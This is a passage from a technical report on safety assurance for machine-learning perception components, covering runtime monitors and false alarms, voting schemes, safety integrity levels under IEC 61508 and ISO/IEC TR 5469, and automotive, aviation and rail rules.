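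All four did badly on unfamiliar images, where a monitor is most needed. The average includes cartoons, sketches and tattoos, which will rarely appear in a workshop camera's images, so the weather results are more relevant. On those, KGFP was only about three percentage points better than the best of the others. Given these results, neither kind of monitor could currently meet a high integrity level alone.

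### The cost of false alarms

A camera that takes ten images per second produces 36,000 an hour. If all of them are harmless, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 1,800 false alarms in that hour. To limit false alarms to one per eight-hour shift, the rate would have to be about 1 in 288,000 images. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but by less than if errors on successive images were independent, because consecutive images are similar. It would also delay the response to a real hazard.

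FAME had no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but this is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, or about one false alarm in every 28 runs. Such a monitor would need far more testing before being allowed to apply the brakes.

False alarms can cause accidents. A car that brakes hard on a clear motorway may be hit from behind, and an operator may be tempted to reach in when a false alarm jams a blade. People also respond to false alarms by weakening the protection, as Uber's engineers did when they suppressed braking for one second.

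The voting rule affects the rates of both missed hazards and false alarms. The following figures assume that each channel misses 1 in 1,000 hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 in 100 harmless situations.

| Rule | Misses per million hazards, independent | Misses per million hazards, 5% shared | False alarms per million harmless situations, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if either of two channels raises an alarm | 1 | 51 | 19,900 |
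| Stop only if both raise an alarm | 1,999 | 1,949 | 100 |
| Stop if at least two of three raise an alarm | 3 | 53 | 298 |

Engineers often use two-out-of-three voting for hardware because it is an attractive compromise. Failures with a shared cause remove much of its advantage and can also increase false alarms.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how common the hazard is. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of 10,000 situations, and missing it does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop. Lowering the miss rate by one percentage point then prevents only about a tenth of the harm caused by raising the false-alarm rate by the same amount, so the most sensitive monitor may not be the safest.

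Bansal and colleagues show that a cautious backup can keep a car from finishing its route even when its lane is clear. In simulation, they placed an obstacle near the car's lane but not in it, and suppressed the learned driver's detection of it. None of the systems they tested hit the obstacle. The learned driver alone finished all ten runs, but with the Perception Simplex backup it finished only one, because the backup repeatedly braked to a stop. When the backup also used the learned driver's estimate of the lane boundaries, the car finished seven. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned driver alone crashed every time, and both versions of the backup prevented every crash.

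Alternatively, the backup can send the constraint back to the planner before taking over. In a separate test, the backup sent the planner the obstacle's location, and the car got past it in 29 of 39 runs. The backup still braked if the new plan was unsafe.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

A monitor for a perception system often depends on the same information as the system it checks. If a raindrop on the lens hides a hand, a second network that receives the same image will probably miss the hand too. FAME's monitor is even less independent because it uses the detections of the network it checks.

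Separate sensors help because a radar, for example, can keep measuring distances when direct sunlight blinds a camera. But they can also fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software can freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and that a calibration error can shift a sensor's measurements while the sensor itself appears healthy. A monitor that examines each sensor separately may miss both problems.

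Bansal and colleagues prove that a backup must not use any learned output that also feeds into the function it is checking. Suppose a network cleans up the sensor data before the obstacle detector receives it. If the network removes a pedestrian and the backup uses the same cleaned data, the detector and the backup may both miss that person. A backup with its own unprocessed LiDAR data would still work.

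The backup is allowed to use lane estimates because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection feeds into the other. But this is a weak form of independence. In the test system, a single network produces both outputs from the same camera and LiDAR, so glare could corrupt both at once. The network might then miss a stopped car and also misjudge the lanes, putting the car's position in the next lane. Perception Simplex would still brake for the car, whereas the version with lane estimates might only release the throttle.

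Bansal and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee because they consider a car with faulty lane detection unsafe anyway. They also say that using lane estimates introduces no new failure modes, but their own formula gives a higher risk than Perception Simplex when both functions fail. The seven completed runs therefore involved some reduction in safety. The size of that reduction depends on how often the two outputs are wrong together, which they did not measure.

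For the blade machine, a light curtain would be a more independent second channel than another camera, because it works on a different physical principle and stops the blade whatever the colour of the glove. But both channels would send stop commands to the same brake, and if it failed, neither could stop the blade.

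## Whether a learned model can hold a safety integrity level

If the manufacturer of the blade machine installs the camera as the only protection, the interlock function still has to meet SIL 2, so an assessor must decide whether a neural network is acceptable in it. Safety engineers disagree about this, partly because a SIL sets both a failure target and a level of rigour in development, and learned models have difficulty meeting either.

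### A failure target and a level of rigour

The interlock's failure target is at most one dangerous failure per million hours for the whole function, from the camera to the brake. The level of rigour sets how thoroughly developers must specify, review and test each part to keep out design faults. Delseny and colleagues use SIL and DAL to mean this level of rigour when they assign one to a learned component.

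In a conventional safety function, nobody has to check the software against the failure target, because the standards apply that target only to random hardware faults (Adler and Klaes, 2022, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*).

IEC 61508 has a separate term, *systematic capability*, for the rigour that one part of a system achieves, graded from SC 1 to SC 4 to match the four SILs. IEC says the third edition distinguishes more clearly between required SIL and achieved systematic capability. A note in IEC's draft of Part 1 also rules out a final SIL for only part of a safety function. Strictly speaking, a learned model therefore cannot hold a SIL, just as a valve or a conventional program cannot. The supplier of the blade camera's network would have to show that the network has the systematic capability for a SIL 2 function, and that the whole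 function meets its failure target despite the network's errors.

Another note in the draft allows applying the SIL concept to hardware that runs any kind of AI. Advertising a chip as suitable for SIL 3 therefore provides no evidence about the network running on it.

Comparisons between AI accuracy and SIL targets are often misleading. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, compares typical AI accuracies of 80% to 99% with tolerable hazard rates per hour and concludes that AI falls short. But accuracy is the share of inputs handled correctly, and converting it to an hourly failure rate requires knowing how often the system has to act. If a network misses 1% of obstacles and a train meets one obstacle a year, the network fails about 1.1 times per million hours, just outside the SIL 2 band. If the train meets one obstacle an hour, the network fails 10,000 times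 per million hours. The paper's conclusion is right for SIL 4 in both cases, but for SIL 2 it depends on how often trains meet obstacles. Lohn adds that a component need not meet the function's target failure rate alone, as the voting rule in the airport sign detector shows.

### The entry on AI in IEC 61508-3

The current edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4 in its table of architecture techniques. Developers may still use such a technique if they justify it and the assessor agrees.

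*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets the entry as advice against using any AI at SIL 2 or above. The reason it gives is that AI may make it harder for a system to meet its specification, avoid design faults, stay simple, behave predictably and have a testable design.

Braband and Schäbe interpret the entry more narrowly. They quote the explanation in Part 7, where AI supports fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision, using rules that developers might derive directly from the specifications. On their reading, the entry concerns a control system that changes its behaviour in response to its own faults, which would make the system unpredictable. It does not apply to a network that detects hands, because detection is the network's normal function.

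The narrow reading fits the text better. Rules derived from a specification suggest the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, which applied explicit rules, and a hand detector has no such specification. Oddly, though, under the narrow reading the standard would discourage a brake-wear forecasting network at SIL 2, because such a network matches the description in Part 7 quite well, but the entry would not cover a network that decides whether to stop the blade.

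Even on the narrow reading, the standard does not approve learned safety functions. Any safety-related program needs the properties listed in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, and the hand detector lacks several of them. The next entry in the table, "dynamic reconfiguration", is also not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives as an example a robot that adjusts its network's parameters during use. A network with frozen parameters avoids this problem. According to the same text, both entries are under review.

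### Usage levels and technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers a classification with two parts. The *usage level* describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system | Possible |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, for example for diagnosis | Not possible |
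| B1 | Used only to develop the safety-related system | Possible in the function developed with it |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety-related system | Not possible |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Not specified |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and behaviour control | Not specified |

The *technology class* describes how far known methods can assure the AI:

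- **Class I:** developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and no known methods can fill the gap.

A further table combines the two:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
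|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Apply an appropriate set of requirements | No suitable properties and methods known as of 2024 |
| D | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Same as Class I | Same as Class I |

The AI may learn only during development at levels A1 to C, but at level D it may also learn in use. One component can contain elements of different classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

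The table has identical entries for levels A1 to C, and developers have to work out the "appropriate set of requirements" from the rest of the document. It also leaves out the SIL, although the definition of Class II depends on it. A set of methods might achieve the risk reduction needed for SIL 1 but not for SIL 4, so the same network could be Class II in one machine and Class III in another.

### Classifying a camera, a wear predictor and an optimiser

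Annex B of the report describes a mobile robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network converts the robot's camera images into a map of distances. Conventional software turns the map into a three-dimensional view and stops the motor if it finds a safety violation. The network is at usage level A1 because it contributes to an automatic safety decision. The annex puts it in Class II because methods are available for each property it needs, such as robustness and verifiability.

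For verifiability, the annex recommends defining a correct output, measuring performance on pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets, and deciding in advance when to stop testing. But it gives no safety integrity level, error rate or test result. The example shows which questions developers should ask, and its Class II rating is based on the availability of methods rather than on evidence that they reduce risk enough.

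A wear predictor is harder to classify. Suppose a network in the blade machine's safety system estimates brake wear and advises a technician when to replace the pads. The network is A2 because it cannot act on its own estimate. If it could stop the machine, it would be A1. The predictor's class depends on the kind of model it uses. A formula with a few coefficients based on known physics could be Class I, but a neural network would probably be Class II at best.

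The report also warns that the evaluation of a diagnostic function can depend on its importance. Suppose dangerous wear occurs in the brake at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the predictor warns in time in 95% of cases, 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour remain, which is within the SIL 3 band. If it warns in time in only 50%, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the SIL 2 band. A missed warning matters much more when the safety calculation relies on the prediction than when technicians also measure the pads every week.

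The pressure vessel from the fault tree example could have an AI optimiser that adjusts the process to save energy. Even if the optimiser runs on a separate computer and cannot alter the overpressure trip, it might run the vessel closer to its limit and raise the frequency of dangerous overpressure from 0.1 to 0.3 per year. The trip would still fail on 0.649% of demands, but the vessel would burst about once in 510 years instead of once in 1,540. The report gives a change in the demand rate as an example of level C, so separate computers are not enough for level D. The engineers must also limit the optimiser's settings so that it cannot make overpressure more frequent. If they cannot, the optimiser must not learn in use.

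### Which software measures carry over

Annex A of the report goes through the techniques in IEC 61508-3 and comments on their use with AI. The main results for a neural network are:

| Measure | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Error-detecting codes, static resource allocation, guaranteed maximum cycle time | Yes |
| Black-box, performance and interface testing | Yes |
| Probabilistic testing | Yes, with a target probability and a systematically specified test set |
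| Impact analysis and regression validation after changes | Yes |
| Diverse monitors | Yes, but the training data should differ as well as the software |
| Tracing requirements into the software | Partly, because some requirements are hard to define |
| Structural test coverage | Partly, because it is less informative than for conventional code |
| Formal verification | Partly, but hardly for a whole AI system |
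| Limits on module size | Only if redefined in terms of parameters, connections or layers |
| Coding standards and restricted programming languages | For the libraries, but very difficult for the model |

Measures carry over easily if they treat the network as a black box or concern the software around it, but are difficult to apply if they depend on a reviewer understanding the design. This difficulty matters most at high integrity levels, where testing is not enough and, as Bloomfield and Rushby argue, developers must also understand how the system works internally.

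For requirements tracing, for example, the annex raises the question of how anyone could define every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. It also mentions person-detection standards that break the task into measurable steps, such as requiring a certain number of pixels to return a value within a stated tolerance. This helps with a distance sensor, but it doesn't define what counts as a hand. Delseny and colleagues suggest that training data could count as detailed requirements, but a reviewer would still have to notice that images of blue gloves were missing.

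A technique labelled "applicable" in this annex is not necessarily sufficient. The annex formally covers only Class I elements, but both neural networks in Annex B are Class II. Some of its judgements are also questionable. For example, it calls stateless design inappropriate for AI, but a frozen image classifier that examines one picture at a time keeps no state between pictures.

### Does the hazard determine the level?

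Braband and Schäbe argue that the SIL a control system needs does not depend on what the system contains. The hazard analysis treats the system as a black box and covers only the consequences of a failure and the other protection available. A robot that carries patients needs a SIL whether its software is learned or hand-written. Whether speech recognition needs one depends on what the machine does with the words.

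This is right about the required level, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text also states that the necessary level of safety does not depend on whether a system uses AI. A lower requirement for AI would expose people to more risk just because the developers chose a different technology. But the black box still has to include everything that can go wrong. Braband and Schäbe suggest that assistance systems normally need no SIL if a human can always override them. The operator in the Tempe crash could override the system but was looking at her phone, so the hazard analysis must also consider whether the human will notice the problem in time.

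Whether a network *achieves* the required level is a separate question. Braband and Schäbe accept that the assessment rules may differ for AI, and want assessors to analyse the model and count its errors towards the budget for random failures. In their view, conventional safety software must be predictable because its systematic faults are negligible, whereas a learned model must be statistically predictable.

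The weakness of this approach is that it relies heavily on the failure target as a substitute for development rigour. If the target is one failure in 100 demands and testers can reproduce realistic demands, a measured failure rate can directly support the claim that the target is met. At SIL 4, no feasible test can provide that support, and nobody knows how to get the missing confidence by analysing a large neural network.

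### Graded measures or a safety case

Adler and Klaes, who presented their proposal in the German research project ExamAI, reject the simple solution of having standards committees write new tables that prescribe measures for data collection, training and testing at each SIL. These measures should be as effective for AI as the existing ones are for conventional software at the same SIL. But the standards do not state how effective the existing measures are, so the committees would have nothing to compare the new ones with.

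They also argue that AI could hardly meet a numerical target. Typical classifiers make errors on between one in ten and one in 1,000 inputs, while SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. This objection is strong for SIL 3 and SIL 4 but much weaker for SIL 1 and SIL 2, which together cover failure rates from one in ten to one in 1,000 in low-demand mode. These figures do not rule out every SIL, although a classifier's general error rate is not its dangerous failure rate.

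The missing effectiveness figures are a more serious problem, although conventional software lacks them too. Engineers trust measures such as code reviews largely because they have decades of experience with them, and they don't yet have comparable experience with measures for learned models.

Graded lists for AI already exist, and Annex C of ISO/IEC TR 5469 reproduces one on the relationship between training data and risks. At the lowest of three grades, developers record the main causes of a possible loss of safety and design the data accordingly. At the middle grade, they analyse the risks to the whole system and the characteristics of its environment. At the highest, they also study past results and use techniques such as fault tree analysis. This guidance is useful, but it does not show that each grade makes the model safer by a known amount.

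Adler and Klaes propose replacing fixed tables of measures with a safety case, which they call an assurance case. Developers would first argue that conventional software could not reasonably replace the learned model, and that the rest of the system limits the consequences of its errors. They would then argue that they have reduced the probability of each critical error as far as reasonably practicable, and that this probability meets a numerical target. The proposal has the same difficulty at SIL 4 as Braband and Schäbe's.

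Experts at the ExamAI workshop were concerned that two auditors might reach different conclusions about the same argument. They also noted that suppliers may not want to reveal their designs, that few people know both safety engineering and data science, and that checklists can be faster and cheaper. These are good reasons to standardise parts of the argument, but they don't show that a checklist is effective.

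Two other schemes fall between these positions. *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) keeps graded levels but adjusts them for the complexity of the AI's task. At the same SIL, a network that monitors a busy street could need stricter measures than one that reads a dial. This makes sense because a street can produce far more unusual inputs, but someone still has to establish which measures work.

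According to Adler and Klaes, the German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 for autonomous and cognitive systems is based on "trustworthiness assurance cases", which cover other qualities as well as safety. In the road sector, ISO/PAS 8800 also builds on an assurance argument. Putzer promoted λ<sub>AI</sub>, a measure similar to a hazard rate, in 2019, but Braband and Schäbe found no concise definition of it. Without one, an assessor cannot tell which errors to count or under which conditions. Morikawa and Matsubara also consider numerical criteria for learned components at different SILs and ASILs.

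### What would show that a training measure works

The automotive example in Annex B of ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes a labelling policy in which two people independently annotate every image and a third annotates a random 10%. Suppose a future standard required this policy at SIL 2 but not at SIL 1. SIL 2 is ten times stricter than SIL 1, so the extra measures it requires should together reduce dangerous failures by a factor of about ten. If each measure halved the failures, four would be enough, but only if their effects multiplied. They might not multiply, because a third annotator and a second batch of glove images, for example, might correct the same errors.

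To measure the effect of the third annotator, researchers could train several networks with the extra labels and several without, then compare how often each group misses a hand. Training usually starts from random parameters, so one good result might be luck. They would also have to test the networks under realistic conditions and count dangerous misses separately from false alarms. Otherwise they might credit a measure that improves one score but worsens another, as adversarial training did in Dong and colleagues' tests.

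The required number of tests depends on how rare the misses are. This table shows how many independent approaches each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting that a measure halves the miss rate, at the usual 5% significance level:

| Miss rate without the measure | Miss rate with the measure | Approaches per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 million | about 470 million |

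The lower row corresponds to the blade camera's SIL 2 target with ten approaches an hour. Demonstrating that target directly takes 30 million approaches, and showing that the measure works at this level takes about 16 times as many for each version. Testing both versions on the same approaches could reduce that number to about a third at best, which is still more than testing the finished network would take.

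Researchers can therefore measure the effect only at higher miss rates and then assume that it also applies to rare failures. This assumption is risky because better labels may halve the misses on partly hidden hands without affecting those on blue gloves. Once developers have fixed the misses on hidden hands, most of the remaining ones could involve gloves.

The evidence would be more convincing if several teams found a similar reduction in dangerous misses on different tasks and reported the results separately for each important condition. Records from machines in use could then show whether the improvement persists. Until such evidence exists, a completed list of training measures only weakly supports a claim of systematic capability. For low-demand functions at SIL 1 and perhaps SIL 2, direct testing can compensate for much of this weakness. At higher levels, it is safer to assign the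 integrity requirement to an independent conventional channel.

### TS 22440 and the next edition of IEC 61508

The planned successor to the technical report TR 5469 is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in three parts. Unlike the report, which only provides information, a technical specification can contain requirements. The German standards body DIN describes Part 1 as a set of requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft in 2026, with comments closing on April 11, according to the Serbian standards institute.

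The final vote on Part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on November 13, 2026. IEC's draft of that part covers Class I software and allows Class II in combination with the additional requirements in TS 22440, but it offers no such route for Class III.

The draft scope of Part 3, the software part, is less clear. IEC lists all three classes in one clause and refers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details, but doesn't state separate conditions for Class II or III. Read literally, the clause would apply the standard to Class III software, for which TR 5469 found no adequate methods, so the wording may be a drafting error.

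The IEC draft of Part 3 also keeps the tables for selecting techniques. Developers of a Class I formula with a few coefficients could use them much as they do now. The network in the blade camera would probably be Class II and would also have to meet TS 22440. If IEC publishes the new edition before TS 22440 is finished, manufacturers will have a standard that permits such networks but lacks the requirements for them.

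## What road, aviation, rail and machinery rules require

Few products reach the market under IEC 61508 alone. Cars, aircraft, trains and machines with blades have their own laws and their own technical standards, which bind manufacturers only where a law or contract requires them. As of December 2026, the binding rules mostly concern the behaviour of the whole vehicle or machine, and the documents on training data and neural networks are mostly guidance or drafts.

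### How ISO/PAS 8800 extends the two automotive standards

ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both to AI elements, such as a trained model. It covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors that could make the vehicle behave unsafely. It focuses on machine learning and describes properties developers can use to argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. It is voluntary, and ISO already lists it for revision.

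*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by Moritz Werling of BMW and colleagues, explains what the three documents still leave out. Suppose a car must detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. ISO 26262 expects developers to correct every deviation they find, but no current perception system meets such a requirement every time, so testers will keep finding violations. ISO 21448 accepts that some errors remain and suggests dividing the risk allowed for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components, but it is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done, so it doesn't specify how often the pedestrian detector may fail.

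Werling and colleagues also observe that ISO/PAS 8800 does not vary its implementation methods by integrity level. For conventional software, ISO 26262 requires stricter methods at ASIL D than at ASIL A, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 applies the same list of methods to a network that triggers emergency braking as to one that dims the headlights.

This looks like a serious gap, but without figures for how well each training measure works, a graded table would have been largely guesswork. The ASIL may also be a poor guide to the performance a network needs, as a worked example from the BMW paper shows. A car in a traffic jam steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car behind it must react or crash. This happens once every 50 hours, and one crash in ten is fatal. If the developers allow one death per billion hours from this situation, the system may fail on no more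 than

10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of these occasions, or one in two million. That amounts to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. The ISO 26262 tables give only ASIL B, because they rate the situation as uncommon (E2). The figures are illustrative, but a list of training methods graded by ASIL would have assigned this demanding task its second-lowest grade.

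BMW's framework treats faults and perception errors separately. Developers follow ISO 26262 for faults, with methods that depend on the ASIL, and estimate the effect of perception errors statistically. In one example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the paper estimates their miss rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, so the voting system would miss about 1.1 pedestrians per 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops.

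The hundredfold saving depends on the sensors' errors being independent. If the sensors shared 5% of their misses, the system would miss roughly ten times as many pedestrians. The framework uses camera, radar and LiDAR channels, with networks trained on separate data sets, to limit shared errors. Under ISO 26262's decomposition rule, each channel still keeps the original ASIL because no channel can satisfy the requirement alone.

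ISO/TS 5083:2025 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating a complete automated driving system. It is the natural document to use for connecting a vehicle's overall risk to its components, but it too is voluntary.

### European approval of automated vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets legally binding conditions for type approval, the official approval of a vehicle model before sale. It covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or as self-parking cars. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle creates no more risk than a human-driven one in comparable service.

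The manufacturer also sets the acceptance criteria. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Demonstrating that rate with the zero-failure bound would take 30 million hours without a death, more than three times Waymo's total. Approval therefore has to rely on the manufacturer's safety argument, which the authority examines through documents, spot checks and tests.

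For some situations the regulation does set exact limits. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time remaining before impact is more than

*v* ÷ (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where *v* is the difference in speed, β the deceleration (normally 6 m/s²), ρ the time needed to start braking (0.1 seconds) and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At a difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. A camera taking ten images per second would have about seven images before that moment and one afterwards, so a network that needs twelve images to confirm an object would be too slow.

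The vehicle must also avoid pedestrians who cross in plain view at up to 5 km/h, provided it is travelling at 60 km/h or less. The Uber car in Tempe was travelling at about 69 km/h, so this requirement would not have applied. However, the regulation's list of example events includes a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, a case that Uber's design omitted. A manufacturer working through that list would at least have had to decide what the software should do in that case.

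The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), lets manufacturers sell self-parking cars in unlimited numbers. Other uses are still limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. A self-parking car may drive at up to 30 km/h and must avoid everything in its path. Its tests use the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object, so a system that cannot detect a crawling child could be tested with a larger dummy unless the approval authority objects. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios, but its staff would first have to notice the omission.

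### The United Nations rules on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, WP.29, a United Nations forum for vehicle regulation, adopted two closely matching sets of rules for automated driving systems under separate treaties. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that countries have to write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law, while Regulation No. 185 lets them recognise one another's type approvals. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Bennett Jones expects Canada, for example, to update its safety standards in the coming years.

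Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object, after which the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them have done so. A UN official also gave a January date in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, although UN News (2026) had reported in June that the new rules would take effect in about a month.

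Draft rules for automated vehicles require them to drive at least as safely as a competent human. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, write a safety case, combine simulation with track and road tests, and monitor vehicles after sale. The drafts rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The draft technical regulation also lets authorities ask for audits, demonstrations or further tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

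This flexibility suits learned systems, because a manufacturer could train a network to pass any fixed list of tests. It also means two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. A separate draft, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, might eventually help. It describes risks in training, data management and use, and gives example practices from standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The group responsible for the driving rules has asked for a mandate to amend them, with final drafts due by January 2029.

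### EASA's learning assurance

Aviation's existing airworthiness rules apply to the manufacturer of any aircraft system, whether or not it uses machine learning. Rules specific to AI were still proposals in September 2026. EASA published its first proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025, and a new issue of its guidance on June 3, 2026, according to its paper for Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). Public comments on the proposal closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

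EASA can assess a product without waiting for these rules. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* quotes Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, as saying that the agency was working on several certification projects and might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026.

The core of EASA's approach is *learning assurance*, a development process for models trained on data. Conventional software development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. For the airport sign detector, the main steps would be:

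1. Define the network's task and its ODD, such as the types of sign, distances, light and weather.
2. Collect and label images, and show that they represent the ODD.
3. Choose the architecture and loss function, and train the network.
4. Test the trained network on new images, including its robustness to small disturbances.
5. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's hardware.
6. Repeat the tests on that hardware, and check the complete function against its requirements.

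Steps 4 and 6 are separate because the conversion can reduce the network's accuracy. Step 2 is harder to complete because there is no general numerical threshold for "representative" data. EASA asks how developers selected and labelled the data and whether the data are representative, so a developer with 10,000 images of signs, twelve of them faded, would have to argue that twelve is enough.

EASA expects more evidence when the risk is higher and when there is more reliance on the AI. If engineers fully and independently check a tool's output, the tool may need no qualification of its own. The guidance also distinguishes among AI that assists people, AI that acts under human oversight, and advanced automation with little or no human intervention. According to AVweb, the June issue of the guidance extended it to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by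 trial and error.

SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry bodies that write much of aviation's technical guidance, have also been preparing a joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, that sets out a process for machine learning. It is meant to give applicants a recognised way to satisfy regulators, much as DO-178C does for conventional software. Industry guidelines for machine learning were still unfinished when Pai wrote in 2025, and EASA's September 2026 paper does not mention the standard.

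### Why aviation expects two requirements

For a conventional aircraft system, engineers assign a DAL to the software and apply the numerical safety objective only to the hardware. Pai expects regulators to require both for a learned component. Rigorous development can remove a mislabelled image or a bug in the training code, but even a model trained without mistakes usually gets some inputs wrong. A DAL does not limit how often that happens, so the component also needs a numerical objective. A numerical objective alone would not be enough, because a test can measure errors only on the kinds of input it includes.

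How much the number helps depends on severity. This table gives aviation's usual objectives for large aircraft and the failure-free flight hours needed to demonstrate each at 95% confidence:

| Failure effect | DAL | Maximum probability per flight hour | Failure-free flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

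Testing can provide evidence for meeting the numerical objective in the first row and, with effort, the second. The objectives in the last two rows are still useful for dividing the allowed risk among components, but developers would need redundancy or formal proof to show that they had met them. Pai writes that the available guidance does not explain which performance measures to use for a learned component or how to derive their limits from the safety objective. Pai tried to do this for the sign detector, but the calculation covered only a minor failure.

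### Hazard rates and practice on the railways

European rail engineers use EN 50126 for safety management, EN 50716 for software and EN 50129 for signalling. EU specifications make this family of standards mandatory for train control. The standards limit each safety function by a *tolerable hazard rate*, using the same bands as IEC 61508 does for functions in continuous use.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by staff of the train manufacturer Alstom, gives examples from the Copenhagen Metro. Door control there is SIL 3, which allows 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour. Speed control and interlocking, which prevents conflicting routes, are SIL 4, which allows 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. The paper gives the SIL 4 limit as one failure in 100,000 years, which is roughly the strict end of the band. The lenient end allows one in about 11,400 years.

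According to the Alstom paper, railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. Besides a flawed comparison of accuracy with hazard rates, the paper gives two better reasons for this limit. Models can fail on inputs unlike their training data, and the rail standards do not fully address the problems specific to AI, so assessors have few criteria for judging a network. Explanations of a network's decisions do not solve this. A common method, SHAP, assigns each input a share of the credit for an output, but it can misrepresent how the model reached its result when inputs are correlated.

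One remedy they discuss is to limit how quickly a network's output can change. A function *f* has a *Lipschitz constant* *K* if

‖*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₂)‖ ≤ *K* × ‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖

for any two inputs. Suppose *K* is 1 and a network reports an obstacle whenever its score exceeds 0.5. If the score for an image is 0.8, no disturbance smaller than 0.3 can change the answer. At a score of 0.52 the margin is only 0.02, and the train could slow down or ask a person to check. Such a margin is quick to compute, but it has the same limitation as a local robustness proof, since the network might give a fallen tree a score of 0.1.

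They also recommend defining an ODD. In rail, the German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004 has set out the steps for doing this since 2025. Once the ODD is defined, monitoring can detect when conditions drift outside it. But if engineers respond by retraining the model, they may also have to revise the ODD, which is slow and expensive.

Railways already use learned models for other tasks. Neural networks predict maintenance needs from track circuits and points, and image classifiers find defects in wheel treads. These uses are compatible with the Alstom account because none has to stop a train. The article qualifies its claim by citing a 1991 rule-based expert system for interlocking as an example of AI that engineers can fully understand, so the exclusion seems to apply to opaque models rather than to everything called AI. The account also comes from one manufacturer, so it is better evidence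 of Alstom's practice than of every railway's, and one approved safety function elsewhere that used an opaque model would contradict it.

### The blade machine under EU law

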